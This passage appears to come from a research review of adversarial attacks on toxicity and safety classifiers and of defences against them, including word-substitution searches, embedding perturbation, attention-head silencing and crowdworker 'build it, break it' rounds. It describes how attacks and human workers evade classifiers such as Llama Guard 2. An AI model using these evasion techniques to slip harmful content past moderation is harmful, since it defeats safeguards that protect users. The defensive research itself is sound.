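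The search makes the problem worse because it keeps the versions that the classifier labels benign, and a good classifier is especially likely to do that when the insult has gone. Ivgi and Berant (2021), in *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training*, found signs of this in other tasks. They asked graduate students to label texts with substitutes chosen either at random or by a search, both from the same strictly filtered list. On film reviews, the students gave the expected label to 98% of the random versions and 96% of the searched ones. On yes/no questions about a passage, the figures were 91.5% and 83.5%. The samples were small, at 50 to 100 originals per task, but the searched versions received the expected label less often in all three tasks.

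Looser attacks produce many more wrong labels. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), 378 people read reviews altered by nine word-replacement attacks. They disagreed with the original label on 28% of the altered reviews, compared with 11% of the unaltered ones. Agreement was lowest for two attacks that take their substitutes from language models, at 55%, close to what guessing between positive and negative would give. Sentiment may be easier to reverse with one word than toxicity is. When Zhu and colleagues had people check a sample of toxic adversarial examples, 88.5% were still toxic, so about one label in nine was wrong.

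Stricter limits reduce these errors but leave far fewer examples. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) adjusted TextFooler, an attack that replaces words with near-synonyms. They raised the minimum similarity it required until people agreed, on average, that the altered reviews kept their meaning, and added a grammar check. The attack's success rate on short film reviews fell from 86.6% to 10.6%. From 9,595 training reviews, the original attack produced 7,382 adversarial examples and the strict one produced 825. Training on the original attack's examples slightly lowered BERT's accuracy on ordinary reviews, while training on the strict attack's examples did not. Neither set made the model significantly more robust.

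Yoo and Qi also found that the source of substitutes affects clean accuracy. On long film reviews, training with neighbours from adjusted word representations raised BERT's accuracy from 94.0% to 94.5%, while training with BERT's own suggestions lowered it to 93.1%. They think the suggestions often changed the text's meaning.

### Filtering the examples

TaeBench is an attempt to keep the large number of examples and remove the bad ones afterwards. Zhu and colleagues ran 25 attacks, 20 of them versions of ToxicTrap, against three classifiers and collected 936,742 adversarial examples. They removed exact duplicates, which halved the collection, then texts with poor grammar and texts that a model classified as unnatural. Finally, they kept only the texts that two other models both classified as toxic. One was Mistral 7B, a general language model shown five worked examples, and the other was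 a RoBERTa classifier trained on 2,600 adversarial examples that people had labelled. This left 264,672 examples.

Human annotators judged 94.2% of the filtered examples toxic, up from 88.5%. They checked only 200 examples at each stage, so the true improvement could be several points larger or smaller. The last filter removed roughly 33,000 harmless texts and 104,000 toxic ones, based on the annotators' percentages. Some of the discarded toxic texts may have been the most useful for training, since toxic texts that the filtering models misclassify are likely to be hard examples.

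To test whether filtering helped, Zhu and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and detoxify, a public toxicity classifier, on Jigsaw comments plus equal numbers of filtered or unfiltered examples. They also tried adding harmless comments altered until a classifier labeled them toxic, repeating these often enough to balance the toxic examples. In the table, "missed" is the share of filtered toxic examples in the test set that the classifier labeled benign, and "false alarms" is the share of altered harmless texts that it labeled toxic.

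| Added to the Jigsaw comments | DistilBERT: missed | False alarms | Clean F1 | detoxify: missed | False alarms | Clean F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 56.4% | 0.814 | 54.3% | 1.6% | 0.840 |
| Unfiltered toxic examples | 16.6% | 76.3% | 0.792 | 22.9% | 23.8% | 0.826 |
| Filtered toxic examples | 14.6% | 75.1% | 0.804 | 23.3% | 23.0% | 0.828 |
| Filtered toxic examples, balanced with harmless ones | 16.3% | 53.0% | 0.820 | 22.9% | 4.0% | 0.824 |

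Filtering made little difference. It improved DistilBERT slightly on all three measures, but detoxify missed slightly more toxic examples after training on the filtered set. This may be because most of the unfiltered examples were already correct, or because about one in seventeen texts in the filtered set was still harmless.

Balancing the training data had a much larger effect. Training on toxic adversarial examples alone, even after filtering, made both classifiers far more likely to flag altered harmless text. Adding harmless examples reversed most or all of that increase and barely changed the share of toxic examples missed. Detoxify's false alarm rates are consistent with a test set of only 126 texts, so they are rough, but DistilBERT showed the same pattern on a larger set. Kang and colleagues altered both toxic and harmless texts for the same reason when they used fixed rules.

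However, harmless adversarial examples are slow to find. The 20 versions of ToxicTrap took about 30 hours to attack the toxic comments in the Jigsaw test set and 406 hours to attack the harmless ones, which are far more numerous. Of the 102,667 harmless examples the attacks produced across all the data, only 4,193 passed the filters.

### Computing cost and stale examples

As training changes a model, examples it once misclassified may soon stop improving it. Developers can generate new ones during training, as Goodfellow and colleagues did for images, but for text each new set requires another search. The searches also get slower as the model improves. ToxicTrap took 16 minutes to attack the original toxic-or-benign Jigsaw classifier and 59 minutes to attack the retrained one.

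Yoo and Qi made the search faster. TextFooler took 17,268 seconds to attack 1,000 long film reviews, largely because it ran the classifier once for every word it ranked. Ranking the words by gradient cut the time to 8,760 seconds, and their complete attack, which also uses a smaller model to check similarity, took 5,988. They generated new examples before each pass through the training data and attacked only 20% of the texts. Attacking more did not make the model more robust.

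Examples made to fool an earlier model are also a poor test of a retrained one. After training with this method, BERT correctly labelled 94% of the film reviews that TextFooler had altered to fool an ordinary BERT model. When Yoo and Qi ran TextFooler again, this time against the retrained model, it still succeeded on 66% of reviews, down from 85%.

In the TaeBench study, Zhu and colleagues tested their retrained classifiers on ready-made examples, and their DistilBERT missed only 14.6% of them. Bespalov and colleagues retrained a DistilBERT on the same comments, but a fresh ToxicTrap attack against it succeeded on 60.3% of texts. The two experiments used different training examples, but the difference in testing probably explains much of the gap.

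Ivgi and Berant measured how much generating new examples during training helps. They compared examples made once before retraining, examples made against the current model at every training step, and random substitutes that required no search. The table shows robust accuracy, the share of texts that a model labels correctly both before and after two different attacks.

| Training | Film reviews | Yes/no questions | Training time, film reviews |
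|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 41.2% | 50.0% | 1× |
| One searched version of each text, made once | 54.3% | 62.3% | 60× |
| Twelve random versions of each text | 60.1% | 63.0% | 11.5× |
| Searched versions, renewed at every step | 78.9% | 68.7% | 271× |

Renewed examples gave by far the best protection on film reviews, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary text, but training took 271 times as long. Examples made once did no better than a dozen random versions, which took about a fifth of the time. A single random version scored 50.3% on film reviews, lower than a single searched one, so searching finds more useful examples. But random versions are quick enough to make that using more of them makes up the difference.

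This comparison casts doubt on the usual practice of searching once and retraining. Bespalov and colleagues did not train a classifier on random substitutes, so their results cannot show how much of the improvement on tweets came from the search rather than from more varied wording. Ivgi and Berant did not test toxicity classifiers, and they substituted only synonyms, whereas ToxicTrap also uses misspellings.

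Some recent work on harmful content does repeat the attack during training. In *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025) combine several classifiers with a network that weights each prediction. They repeatedly generate adversarial examples, train the classifiers with the weighting network fixed, and then train the network with the classifiers fixed. They use separate data for the two parts because a weighting network trained on the classifiers' training data could overestimate how reliable the classifiers are on new text.

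## Perturbing the model's internal representation of words

Searching for altered words is slow because text, unlike the numbers a model uses to represent words, cannot change gradually. A single gradient gives the direction in which to shift those numbers. Training on the shifted numbers takes roughly twice as long as ordinary training, but far less time than repeating a search at every step.

### The fast gradient method

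A token's embedding is the list of numbers that represents it. BERT's embeddings have 768 numbers each. An embedding is a point in a space where tokens that people use in similar ways tend to lie close together.

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, adapted adversarial training from images to text by perturbing the embeddings. Each training step goes as follows:

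1. The model computes its loss on the clean text.
2. The program computes g, the gradient of that loss with respect to the embeddings.
3. It adds r = ε × g / ‖g‖ to the embeddings. Here ‖g‖ is the length of g, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so r always has length ε.
4. The model computes its loss on the perturbed embeddings, with the same label, and the program adjusts the weights to lower the sum of the two losses.

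In an invented example, the one-word comment "clown" is labeled "toxic" and has the two-number embedding (1, 0.5). The classifier multiplies the first number by 3 and the second by 4, adds the results and subtracts 3, giving z = 2. It converts z to a toxicity score with 1 / (1 + e^−z), so the score is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. Raising either number would raise the score and lower the loss, so both components of the loss gradient, (−0.36, −0.48), are negative. The gradient's length is 0.60. Scaling it to length ε = 0.5 gives the perturbation r = (−0.3, −0.4), which moves the embedding to (0.7, 0.1). Now z is −0.5, the score is 0.38 and the loss is 0.97. Training then adjusts the model to reduce the sum of the two losses, 1.10.

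The direction of the step matters more than its length. A step of (0.4, −0.3) is just as long but at right angles to the gradient, and it leaves the score at 0.88. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, nearly every random direction is almost at right angles to the gradient. Miyato and colleagues therefore expected random noise to be a weak substitute for adversarial steps. On film reviews, every version of adversarial training beat every version of random noise.

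A model could learn very large embeddings, which a perturbation of length ε would hardly affect. Developers can prevent this by rescaling the embeddings to a fixed average and spread, but they still have to choose ε and the weight of the adversarial loss. *AutoTail-BSFGM* (2026), which sorts Chinese research abstracts by discipline, uses an ε of 0.3 and gives the adversarial loss half weight. The method slows training but doesn't make the finished model larger or slower.

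### Several smaller steps

One long step works well only if the gradient stays much the same along the way. In a deep network it usually changes. Projected gradient descent, the attack that Mądry and colleagues used on images, therefore takes several short steps and recalculates the gradient after each:

> r ← P( r + α × g / ‖g‖ )

Here α is the length of a step, and the projection P shortens r to length ε whenever r is longer than that. Many versions limit the change to each number separately rather than the total length. In *Imbalanced Adversarial Training with Reweighting*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2021) took ten steps on images, each a quarter of the permitted change, so without the projection the perturbation could have gone well over the limit.

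In the "clown" example, three steps of 0.2 would give a perturbation 0.6 long, which the projection would shorten to 0.5. The embedding would again end at (0.7, 0.1), because the gradient's direction never changes in such a simple classifier. Extra steps help only where the direction changes, and each one requires another forward and backward pass through the model. Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026) report in *Semantic Aggregated Adversarial Training Framework for Hate Speech Detection* that training on a set of tweets took 15 minutes normally, 28 minutes with one gradient step and 158 minutes with several.

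### Points that match no text

The point (0.7, 0.1) may not be the embedding of any word. BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 tokens, so the real embeddings are isolated points. If the nearest one were "joker" at (0.5, 0.3), an attacker could post that word and get a score of 0.43, slightly worse for them than the calculated 0.38.

Small shifts to an embedding also cannot reproduce every real disguise. A misspelling such as "clwon" may be split into more tokens than "clown", and changing the original embedding cannot add tokens to the text. A model that withstands every perturbation of length ε may therefore still fail on the misspelling.

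For these reasons Miyato and colleagues proposed their method only as a way to make classifiers more accurate on ordinary text, not as a defence. It did improve accuracy. A variant that also learns from unlabelled reviews, by training the model to keep its prediction the same under perturbation, lowered the error on film reviews from 7.39% to 5.91%. *SemRoDe*, by Formento, Feng and colleagues, describes the gains from adversarial training against word-level attacks as limited.

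### BERT and RoBERTa under a gradient attack

In *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, Furniturewala and Zubiaga tested gradient training on toxicity classifiers. They trained BERT and RoBERTa separately on 50,000 of the 2019 Jigsaw comments and on 50,000 ToxiGen texts, then attacked the four resulting classifiers with a program that uses gradients to shift the embeddings over ten steps and then replaces them with those of the nearest valid tokens. When the program changed "observations" to "terms" in a sentence that called people imbeciles, the classifier no longer flagged the sentence.

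They compared three defences. Gradient training used the fast gradient method with ε = 1. Augmentation added one adversarial text for every three clean ones. The third defence disabled parts of the trained model without retraining it. Each cell below gives percentage accuracy on clean texts, then on adversarial texts.

| Defence | BERT, Jigsaw | RoBERTa, Jigsaw | BERT, ToxiGen | RoBERTa, ToxiGen |
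|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9 / 0.0 | 94.5 / 0.0 | 82.3 / 0.2 | 86.2 / 0.0 |
| Gradient training | 95.0 / 42.7 | 94.9 / 69.0 | 83.2 / 35.0 | 86.9 / 38.7 |
| Augmentation | 88.7 / 65.8 | 83.6 / 59.1 | 82.9 / 45.3 | 86.5 / 58.9 |
| Silencing two attention heads | 94.7 / 66.0 | 93.9 / 73.1 | 81.4 / 29.1 | 85.5 / 29.8 |

The zeros in the top row exaggerate how badly the undefended classifiers did, because the adversarial test texts are ones that had already fooled them. The attack succeeded on 68% of the Jigsaw comments for BERT but only 33% for RoBERTa, and on 69% of the ToxiGen statements for BERT and 61% for RoBERTa. The percentages in the table are consistent with fixed test sets of 242 to 512 such texts. If so, silencing heads and augmentation differ by a single text for BERT on Jigsaw (66.0% and 65.8%). Furniturewala and Zubiaga also don't report a new attack on the retrained models,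 which Yoo and Qi found to be a much harder test.

They write that gradient training "collapses catastrophically" on Jigsaw. BERT's 42.7% seems to contradict this because the table gives results from the best epoch, an epoch being one pass through the training data. BERT's adversarial accuracy rose from 30.8% after the first epoch to 42.7% after the third, fell to 10.9% after the fourth and 6.0% after the fifth, and then stayed between 11% and 20%. RoBERTa's 69.0% came after the first epoch, and its accuracy fell to 12.4% after the second. Neither model collapsed on ToxiGen, where BERT stayed between 31% and 35% and RoBERTa improved until the ninth epoch.

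Clean accuracy on Jigsaw stayed between 93% and 95% throughout, so a developer tracking only clean accuracy would not have noticed the collapse. Knowing when to stop training requires a separate set of adversarial texts. In all four cases, the chosen epoch had the highest adversarial accuracy, so the figures for gradient training are somewhat inflated.

Augmentation, by contrast, lowered clean accuracy on Jigsaw. Only 7.9% of Jigsaw comments are toxic, so a program that flagged nothing would be right 92.1% of the time. Both augmented models were right less often than that, so they must have flagged many harmless comments. On ToxiGen, augmentation did not lower clean accuracy and gave the best protection of the three defences.

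A more serious problem with the Jigsaw figures is that only 583 of the 7,400 comments the program attacked were toxic. At least 88% of the texts that fooled BERT, and at least 76% of those that fooled RoBERTa, were therefore harmless comments that the attack caused to be flagged. A classifier that flagged nothing would get all of these right and so beat every defence in the table. High adversarial accuracy on Jigsaw is thus poor evidence that a classifier can catch disguised abuse. The ToxiGen results are more informative, because about half of the attacked statements were toxic. On ToxiGen, gradient training recovered only 35% to 39% of the texts, fewer than random guessing would.

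Larger models are vulnerable to the same attack. It succeeded on 80.5% of 2,000 ToxiGen statements against Llama Guard 2, Meta's eight-billion-parameter safety classifier. Examples made to fool BERT or RoBERTa on ToxiGen fooled Llama Guard 2 in only 8% to 15% of cases overall, but in 31% to 42% of cases for toxic statements, which are the ones a person evading moderation would post.

### Silencing attention heads

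An attention head determines how much information each token takes in from each of the others. The versions of BERT and RoBERTa tested here have 144 heads each. Furniturewala and Zubiaga set the output of one head at a time to zero and measured how the loss changed on adversarial texts. If the loss fell, that head had contributed to the error.

On Jigsaw, a single head mattered far more than the rest. Silencing it raised adversarial accuracy by 50.5 points for BERT and 70.4 for RoBERTa. The researchers identified the heads on half of the adversarial texts, and silencing them worked equally well on the other half, to within a point. On ToxiGen, silencing the best single head recovered only about 24 points. The researchers conclude that the Jigsaw classifiers depend on a bottleneck, which the attack exploits, while the ToxiGen classifiers rely on many heads. They also attribute the collapse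 of gradient training to the bottleneck, but they did not test this, for example by silencing the head during training.

The same heads detect toxicity. To show this, the researchers varied the share of toxic texts in the Jigsaw test sets and silenced two heads. The table gives the changes in accuracy in percentage points.

| Share of test texts that are toxic | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
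| BERT: loss on clean texts | 0.9 | 9.6 | 18.6 |
| BERT: gain on adversarial texts | 66.5 | 36.4 | 7.3 |
| RoBERTa: loss on clean texts | 1.7 | 19.5 | 36.9 |
| RoBERTa: gain on adversarial texts | 87.1 | 48.6 | 9.9 |

The gains shrink almost linearly as the share of toxic texts rises, and the line, if extended, reaches zero when every text is toxic. Silencing therefore corrected harmless comments that the attack had caused to be flagged as toxic, but almost none of the toxic comments that had escaped detection. It also made the classifiers miss more undisguised abuse. Extending the losses in the same way gives a drop in recall of about 20 points for BERT and 40 for RoBERTa. The losses on clean text in the main comparison were only 0.2 and 0.6 points because few of those comments were toxic.

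Silencing was more useful on ToxiGen. When 90% of the texts were toxic, it raised adversarial accuracy by 15.5 points for BERT and 38.4 for RoBERTa, while changing clean accuracy by less than two points. For Llama Guard 2, silencing one of its 1,024 heads raised adversarial accuracy on ToxiGen from 3.3% to 40.6%, but the researchers did not measure the effect on clean text.

### Differences between target groups

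Furniturewala and Zubiaga also sorted adversarial texts by the group they mention and silenced two heads in each classifier. For BERT on Jigsaw, accuracy rose by 49.7 points on comments about Black people, 57.5 on comments about white people and 90 on comments about Hindus. On ToxiGen, both models gained the most accuracy on statements about Native Americans (40.6 and 43.2 points) and much less on those about Chinese people or people with disabilities. The smallest gain, 9.8 points, was on statements about Chinese people.

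They take the differences to mean that some groups are more vulnerable than others. But several groups, including Hindus, had fewer than 30 adversarial comments, and the ToxiGen sets held only about 700 statements for 13 groups. The mix of labels could also produce such gaps. Silencing on Jigsaw rescues mainly harmless comments, so a group with a higher share of toxic comments will appear to recover less. The comparison by group covers only silencing, although group results for gradient training and augmentation would be more useful to a developer choosing between them.

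### Why rare toxic examples make training harder

A shortage of toxic texts distorts adversarial training as well as the tests. Most of the research on this uses images. Wang and colleagues trained an image classifier on ten kinds of object, with 5,000 pictures each of five kinds and 50 each of the others. Accuracy on the common kinds was about twice that on the rare kinds after ordinary training, and about 16 times that on the rare kinds after adversarial training. The adversarially trained model never recognised three of the five rare kinds, even in unaltered pictures.

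Cho, Lee and Kim (2025), in *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation*, derive the effect for a simple case. Each example has n features, which average +η in the common class and −η in the rare one, with a variance of 1. The common class is r times as frequent, and an attacker may shift each feature by up to ε, which is smaller than η. The error on attacked examples of the rare class is then

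> ordinary training: Φ( −√n (η − ε) + ln r / (2 √n η) )
>
> adversarial training: Φ( −√n (η − ε) + ln r / (2 √n (η − ε)) )

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The formulas differ only in the last denominator. With two features, η = 1, ε = 0.5 and equal classes, both errors are 24%. If the common class is five times as frequent, the error is 45% after ordinary training and 67% after adversarial training, so the defence leaves the rare class easier to attack than before.

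This happens because a model trained for the worst case has to treat the classes as if they were closer together, with averages at η − ε instead of η. The more the classes overlap, the more the best guess depends on which class is common. For a toxicity classifier, the common class is "harmless". Cho and colleagues saw the same reversal on rare classes in an image experiment with small perturbations, even though adversarial training improved overall robustness. Such a failure doesn't show in an overall figure, so *TAET* (2025) proposes a class-balanced measure of robustness.

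Giving rare examples more weight, the usual remedy for imbalance, works badly in adversarial training. Wang and colleagues tested it on many pictures of cats and few of horses, giving each horse picture 150 times the weight of a cat picture. Accuracy on unaltered horse pictures rose from 0% to about 60%, while accuracy on cats fell from 100% to 60%. In ordinary training, the same weighting hardly affected accuracy on the common class. When classes overlap, moving the boundary to include more of one class excludes much of the other.

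### Pulling the classes apart

Zhang and colleagues applied these ideas to hate speech. Their method starts from a weighted version of the worst-case loss:

> (1/N) × sum over texts i of [ ωᵢ × max over δ in S of L(θ, xᵢ + δ, yᵢ) ]

N is the number of texts, δ is a perturbation from the allowed set S, and the weight ωᵢ is larger for the rarer class. Large weights on a few texts encourage overfitting. The researchers derive an upper limit on the gap between training and test performance, and this limit grows with the square root of the sum of the squared weights. If 50 of 1,000 texts are hateful and the weights average 1 and give both classes equal influence, the limit is 2.3 times as high as with equal weights for every text.

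To counter this, they add semantic aggregation, which moves the averages of the two classes apart in the model's internal representation and draws the texts of each class closer together. For a linear classifier with weights of total length 1, they show that the error under attack is at most σ² / (γ − ε)², where σ is the spread of a class and γ its distance from the boundary. With σ = 0.5, γ = 2 and ε = 1, this bound is 25%. Increasing γ to 3 lowers it to about 6%.

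Wang and colleagues had pursued the same aim on images with this additional loss:

> average over same-class examples p of −ln [ exp(zᵢ · zₚ / τ) / sum over all other examples a of exp(zᵢ · zₐ / τ) ]

Here z is the model's internal representation of an adversarial example, the dot product measures how similar two representations are, and τ sets how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. If an example has a similarity of 2 to one example from its own class and 2 to one from another class, the loss is 0.69 with τ = 1. If the similarity to the example from the other class drops to 0, the loss falls to 0.13. With a class imbalance of 100 to 1, the best version of the method reached 18.9% robust accuracy on rare classes, compared with 1.6% for plain adversarial training and 16.3% for the best existing weighting scheme.

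Zhang and colleagues report much larger gains on hate speech. They tested models with white-box attacks that change words in three datasets: the Davidson tweets, ToxiGen, and Latent Hatred, a collection of implicit hate speech. Their recall figures are for the attacked texts.

| Training | Davidson tweets: recall | Davidson tweets: attack success | Latent Hatred: recall | ToxiGen: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
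| Ordinary | 0.490 | 72.7% | 0.272 | 0.296 |
| One gradient step | 0.052 | 51.7% | 0.097 | 0.356 |
| Several gradient steps | 0.085 | 35.4% | 0.133 | 0.364 |
| With weights and semantic aggregation | 0.775 | 15.9% | 0.615 | 0.383 |

Plain gradient training halved the attack success rate on the Davidson tweets, but the model then missed more than 90% of hateful tweets. Attacks failed more often largely because the model labelled almost everything harmless. On ToxiGen, where half of the statements are toxic, the same training raised recall. This fits the explanation based on class imbalance from the image experiments.

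Semantic aggregation also helped only on the imbalanced data. In a separate set of runs, it raised the method's recall under attack from 0.189 to 0.596 on Latent Hatred and from 0.456 to 0.723 on the OffensEval tweets, but recall hardly changed on ToxiGen (from 0.362 to 0.365). Clean F1 rose from 0.588 to 0.657 on Latent Hatred and fell from 0.758 to 0.737 on ToxiGen.

The advantage shrinks against other attack programs. On the Davidson tweets, the method's F1 was 0.79 under the word-level attack in the table but between 0.34 and 0.61 under four published attacks. Against three of these, at least one existing classifier without the new training did better. The averages reported for repeated runs under attack on those tweets also cannot all be correct. F1 is 0.784, precision is 0.764 and recall is 0.741, but F1 can never exceed the mean of precision and recall.

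## Asking people to fool the classifier, then retraining it

Attack programs start from existing text, whether they swap words or shift embeddings, but people can write new text, including offensive remarks that contain no insult to disguise. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) asked crowdworkers to write messages that a toxicity classifier would miss. They retrained the classifier on those messages and then had workers attack the new version.

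### Build, break, fix, repeat

The method, a form of dynamic adversarial data collection, borrows its name from an approach to writing secure software. It has four steps:

1. Build: train a classifier on existing data. Dinan and colleagues trained BERT on about 115,000 of the 2018 Jigsaw comments from Wikipedia.
2. Break: ask workers for messages that they consider offensive but the classifier labels safe.
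3. Fix: train a new classifier on the original data plus all the messages collected so far.
4. Repeat: give workers the new classifier to attack, and return to step 2.

"Offensive" meant anything unacceptable in a friendly chat with a new online acquaintance. Workers could earn five points per session, which had no effect on their pay, and had two tries at each point. They saw the classifier's verdict after every try, so they could learn from a failed first try. Half the time, workers also received a topic to write about, such as commuting or Gouda cheese, which made the messages more varied.

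From the second round on, a message counted only if it fooled both the original classifier and the latest one. Dinan and colleagues do not explain this rule. It excludes messages that fooled only the latest classifier, which would show only that retraining had made the classifier forget something. Fewer than 1% of messages in rounds two and three were of this kind, so the rule made little difference.

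Since workers wrote only offensive messages, a classifier trained on those alone could label everything offensive. Dinan and colleagues therefore added nine safe messages for every offensive one, roughly the proportion in the Wikipedia data. The safe messages came from chats between strangers about their interests, and two workers checked each one. Nobody wrote harmless messages that looked offensive, so the loop targeted abuse the classifier had missed and did little to prevent false alarms.

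### Adversarial messages against ordinary ones

Retraining might help only because it adds data, or because chat messages differ from Wikipedia comments. To separate these effects from that of adversarial collection, Dinan and colleagues built two datasets of the same size. One had 1,000 offensive messages from each of three adversarial rounds. For the other, workers wrote 3,000 offensive messages under the same instructions but with no classifier to fool. The researchers kept a tenth of each set for testing.

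The classifier became much harder to fool. Workers' average score fell from 4.56 out of 5 in the first round to 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third, and the share of messages that got past it fell from 74% to 31% and then 18%. These figures are good evidence of robustness because workers could change tactics for each new classifier. However, workers did not attack the classifiers trained on ordinary messages, so the scores don't show how much of the improvement came from adversarial collection.

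The test sets allow that comparison. The table gives F1 on offensive messages, on a scale from 0 to 100. Every classifier was also trained on the Wikipedia comments.

| Test messages | Wikipedia only | 3,000 ordinary messages | Adversarial round 1 | Rounds 1 and 2 | Rounds 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, round 1 | 0.0 | 68.6 | 71.8 | 79.0 | 78.2 |
| Adversarial, round 2 | 0.0 | 31.8 | 0.0 | 64.4 | 62.1 |
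| Adversarial, round 3 | 0.0 | 13.7 | 32.1 | 0.0 | 59.9 |
| Adversarial, all rounds | 0.0 | 41.8 | 40.6 | 55.5 | 67.6 |
| Ordinary | 68.1 | 88.0 | 83.0 | 85.3 | 83.7 |

Every adversarial message that Dinan and colleagues collected had fooled the original classifier, so its recall and F1 on those messages are zero. For the same reason, the classifier from round one scores zero on round two, and the classifier from round two scores zero on round three.

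These zeros also distort the pooled scores. The whole rise from 55.5 to 67.6 after the third round of training comes from round-three messages, on which the previous classifier could score only zero. The final classifier did slightly worse than its predecessor on the first two rounds, so the rise doesn't show that the third round of training helped against adversarial messages in general. Workers never attacked the final classifier with single messages, so it is the only adversarially trained classifier without a zero in its average.

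Training on 3,000 ordinary messages fixed most of the weaknesses that workers found in round one. It raised F1 on that round from 0 to 68.6, close to the 71.8 from training on 1,000 adversarial messages. The original classifier was trained only on Wikipedia comments, so any offensive chat messages probably helped. Ordinary messages helped much less against later rounds. On round three, the classifier trained on them caught 8 of 100 offensive messages, while the final adversarially trained classifier caught 50.

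Over all three rounds, the final adversarial classifier caught 65% of the adversarial messages and the ordinary one caught 29%. Part of this difference may come from the threshold because, judging from the precision and recall figures, the adversarial classifier flagged about 3% of safe messages and the ordinary one about 1%. Dinan and colleagues set each classifier's threshold on messages of the kind it had trained on and do not report AUC. Lowering the ordinary classifier's threshold would have caught more adversarial messages, but nobody measured how many. The adversarial classifier did worse than the ordinary one on ordinary offensive messages (83.7 against 88.0) and lost about five points on the original Wikipedia test.

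### Fewer swear words, more negation

Attackers quickly stopped swearing because the classifier already caught it. Annotators compared 100 ordinary messages with 100 from the first adversarial round, without knowing which set each message came from.

| Feature of the message | Ordinary | Adversarial, round 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Profanity | 13% | 0% |
| Other offensive words, such as "idiot" | 12% | 5% |
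| Negation | 12% | 23% |
| Figurative language | 11% | 19% |
| Needs knowledge of the world | 8% | 14% |
| Sarcasm | 3% | 6% |

One adversarial message used the phrase "snakes hiding in the grass", in which no single word is offensive. Others relied on background knowledge, for instance that many cultures find eating cats offensive. The samples are small, so the smaller differences, such as the one in sarcasm, could be due to chance.

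A word count over the full sets confirms the main trend. Words from a list of obscenities appeared in 18.2% of ordinary messages but in 2.6%, 1.5% and 1.2% of messages from the three adversarial rounds. The word "not" appeared in 2.8% of ordinary messages and 9.8% of those from round three. The targets also changed in the annotated samples, where bullying fell from 60% of messages to 28% and attacks on protected groups rose from 16% to 25%.

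This explains why collecting more ordinary messages helped so little against the later rounds. When asked to write something offensive, people usually write an insult, which a classifier can recognise by its vocabulary. Collecting more messages therefore mostly adds more insults.

### The cost of later rounds

Each round costs more than the last because more attempts fail. At the success rates Dinan and colleagues report, collecting 1,000 successful messages would take about 1,350 attempts in round one, 3,200 in round two and 5,500 in round three. *Dynabench* (2021), which describes a platform for collecting such data, also predicts that costs will rise as models become more robust.

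Researchers have run larger comparisons on other language tasks, which make it easier to judge whether the extra cost is worthwhile. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned workers to write either questions meant to fool a model or ordinary questions. Compared with training on the ordinary questions, training on the adversarial ones usually gave better results on other adversarial tests (by 6 to 9 points for one RoBERTa model) but worse results on twelve datasets from other sources.

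Some of the harm came from keeping only the successful attacks. Kaushik and colleagues also trained models on a random selection of all the questions that workers had written to fool BERT, including those that failed. After this training, RoBERTa answered 48.0% of a set of BERT-fooling questions exactly right, compared with 49.2% after training on successful attacks alone and 42.9% after training on ordinary questions. On ordinary questions it scored 72.5%, compared with 67.9% after training on successful attacks alone. Dinan and colleagues trained only on messages that had fooled the classifier. By round three, this excluded more than four fifths of what workers wrote, some of which might have been useful.

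Kaushik and colleagues tested a single round. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) ran twenty rounds in which workers wrote examples for a model that decides whether a statement follows from a paragraph. They kept this feasible by using only ten paragraphs and collecting 550 statements per round. One group of workers wrote without a model, another tried to fool a model that never changed, and a third tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round. At least three other workers checked each label.

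The test consisted of about 1,000 statements that experts wrote without trying to fool a model. After four rounds, the model trained on ordinary statements was the most accurate, but it soon stopped improving. After twenty rounds, the model trained on statements from the third group made 26% fewer errors than the ordinary one. It also beat the model trained on attacks against an unchanging target, so retraining between rounds helped. Dinan and colleagues stopped after three rounds of single messages, a point at which ordinary data was still ahead in the experiment by Wallace and colleagues. The comparison is loose because the tasks and the sizes of the rounds differ.

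### Messages that offend only in context

Some messages are offensive only as replies. In one example from Dinan and colleagues, someone mentions working at a gas station, and the other person answers, "i need to follow my dream to not work in a gas station". The reply alone gives a classifier little evidence of the insult.

In a fourth round, workers saw part of a chat and had to continue it with an offensive reply that fooled both the original classifier and the one from round three. Neither classifier was given the earlier messages. The average score rose from 1.6 to 2.89. The replies were shorter than earlier attacks, averaging 37 characters compared with 46 in round three.

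The paper also reports that 77% of the messages in this round got past both classifiers, which is inconsistent with the average score of 2.89 out of 5. That score means workers succeeded on 58% of the points, and each point took at least one message, so no more than about 58% of messages should have got through. Both figures are far above the 18% in round three.

Dinan and colleagues then trained classifiers on 3,000 of these replies, again with nine safe ones for each. BERT's F1 rose from 56.8 without the earlier messages to 60.5 with them. A second version of BERT marked which words belonged to the reply and which to the earlier conversation, and its F1 rose from 59.0 to 66.4. Each score is an average over five training runs, which varied by about two points.

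Including the rest of the conversation as context lowered the F1 of fastText, a simpler classifier, from 37.1 to 23.6. FastText averages the vectors of all the words it receives, so the added text reduces the influence of a few offensive words in a short reply.

### Provoking a chatbot

In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020), the same group next had people attack a chatbot instead of a classifier. Workers held 14-message conversations with the chatbot and tried to provoke it into saying something offensive. They labelled each of its replies as safe or unsafe, and three other people checked the labels. The group then used messages from both sides to train a classifier that could block offensive replies.

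The resulting dataset, Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, contains 5,784 conversations and 78,874 messages. About 40% of the messages are offensive, and chatbots wrote a third of those. Because the workers were trying to fool a chatbot, many of these messages are not adversarial examples for a classifier. But some chatbots had a classifier attached, and those were harder to provoke. One chatbot's replies were offensive 29% of the time without a classifier and 10% with one.

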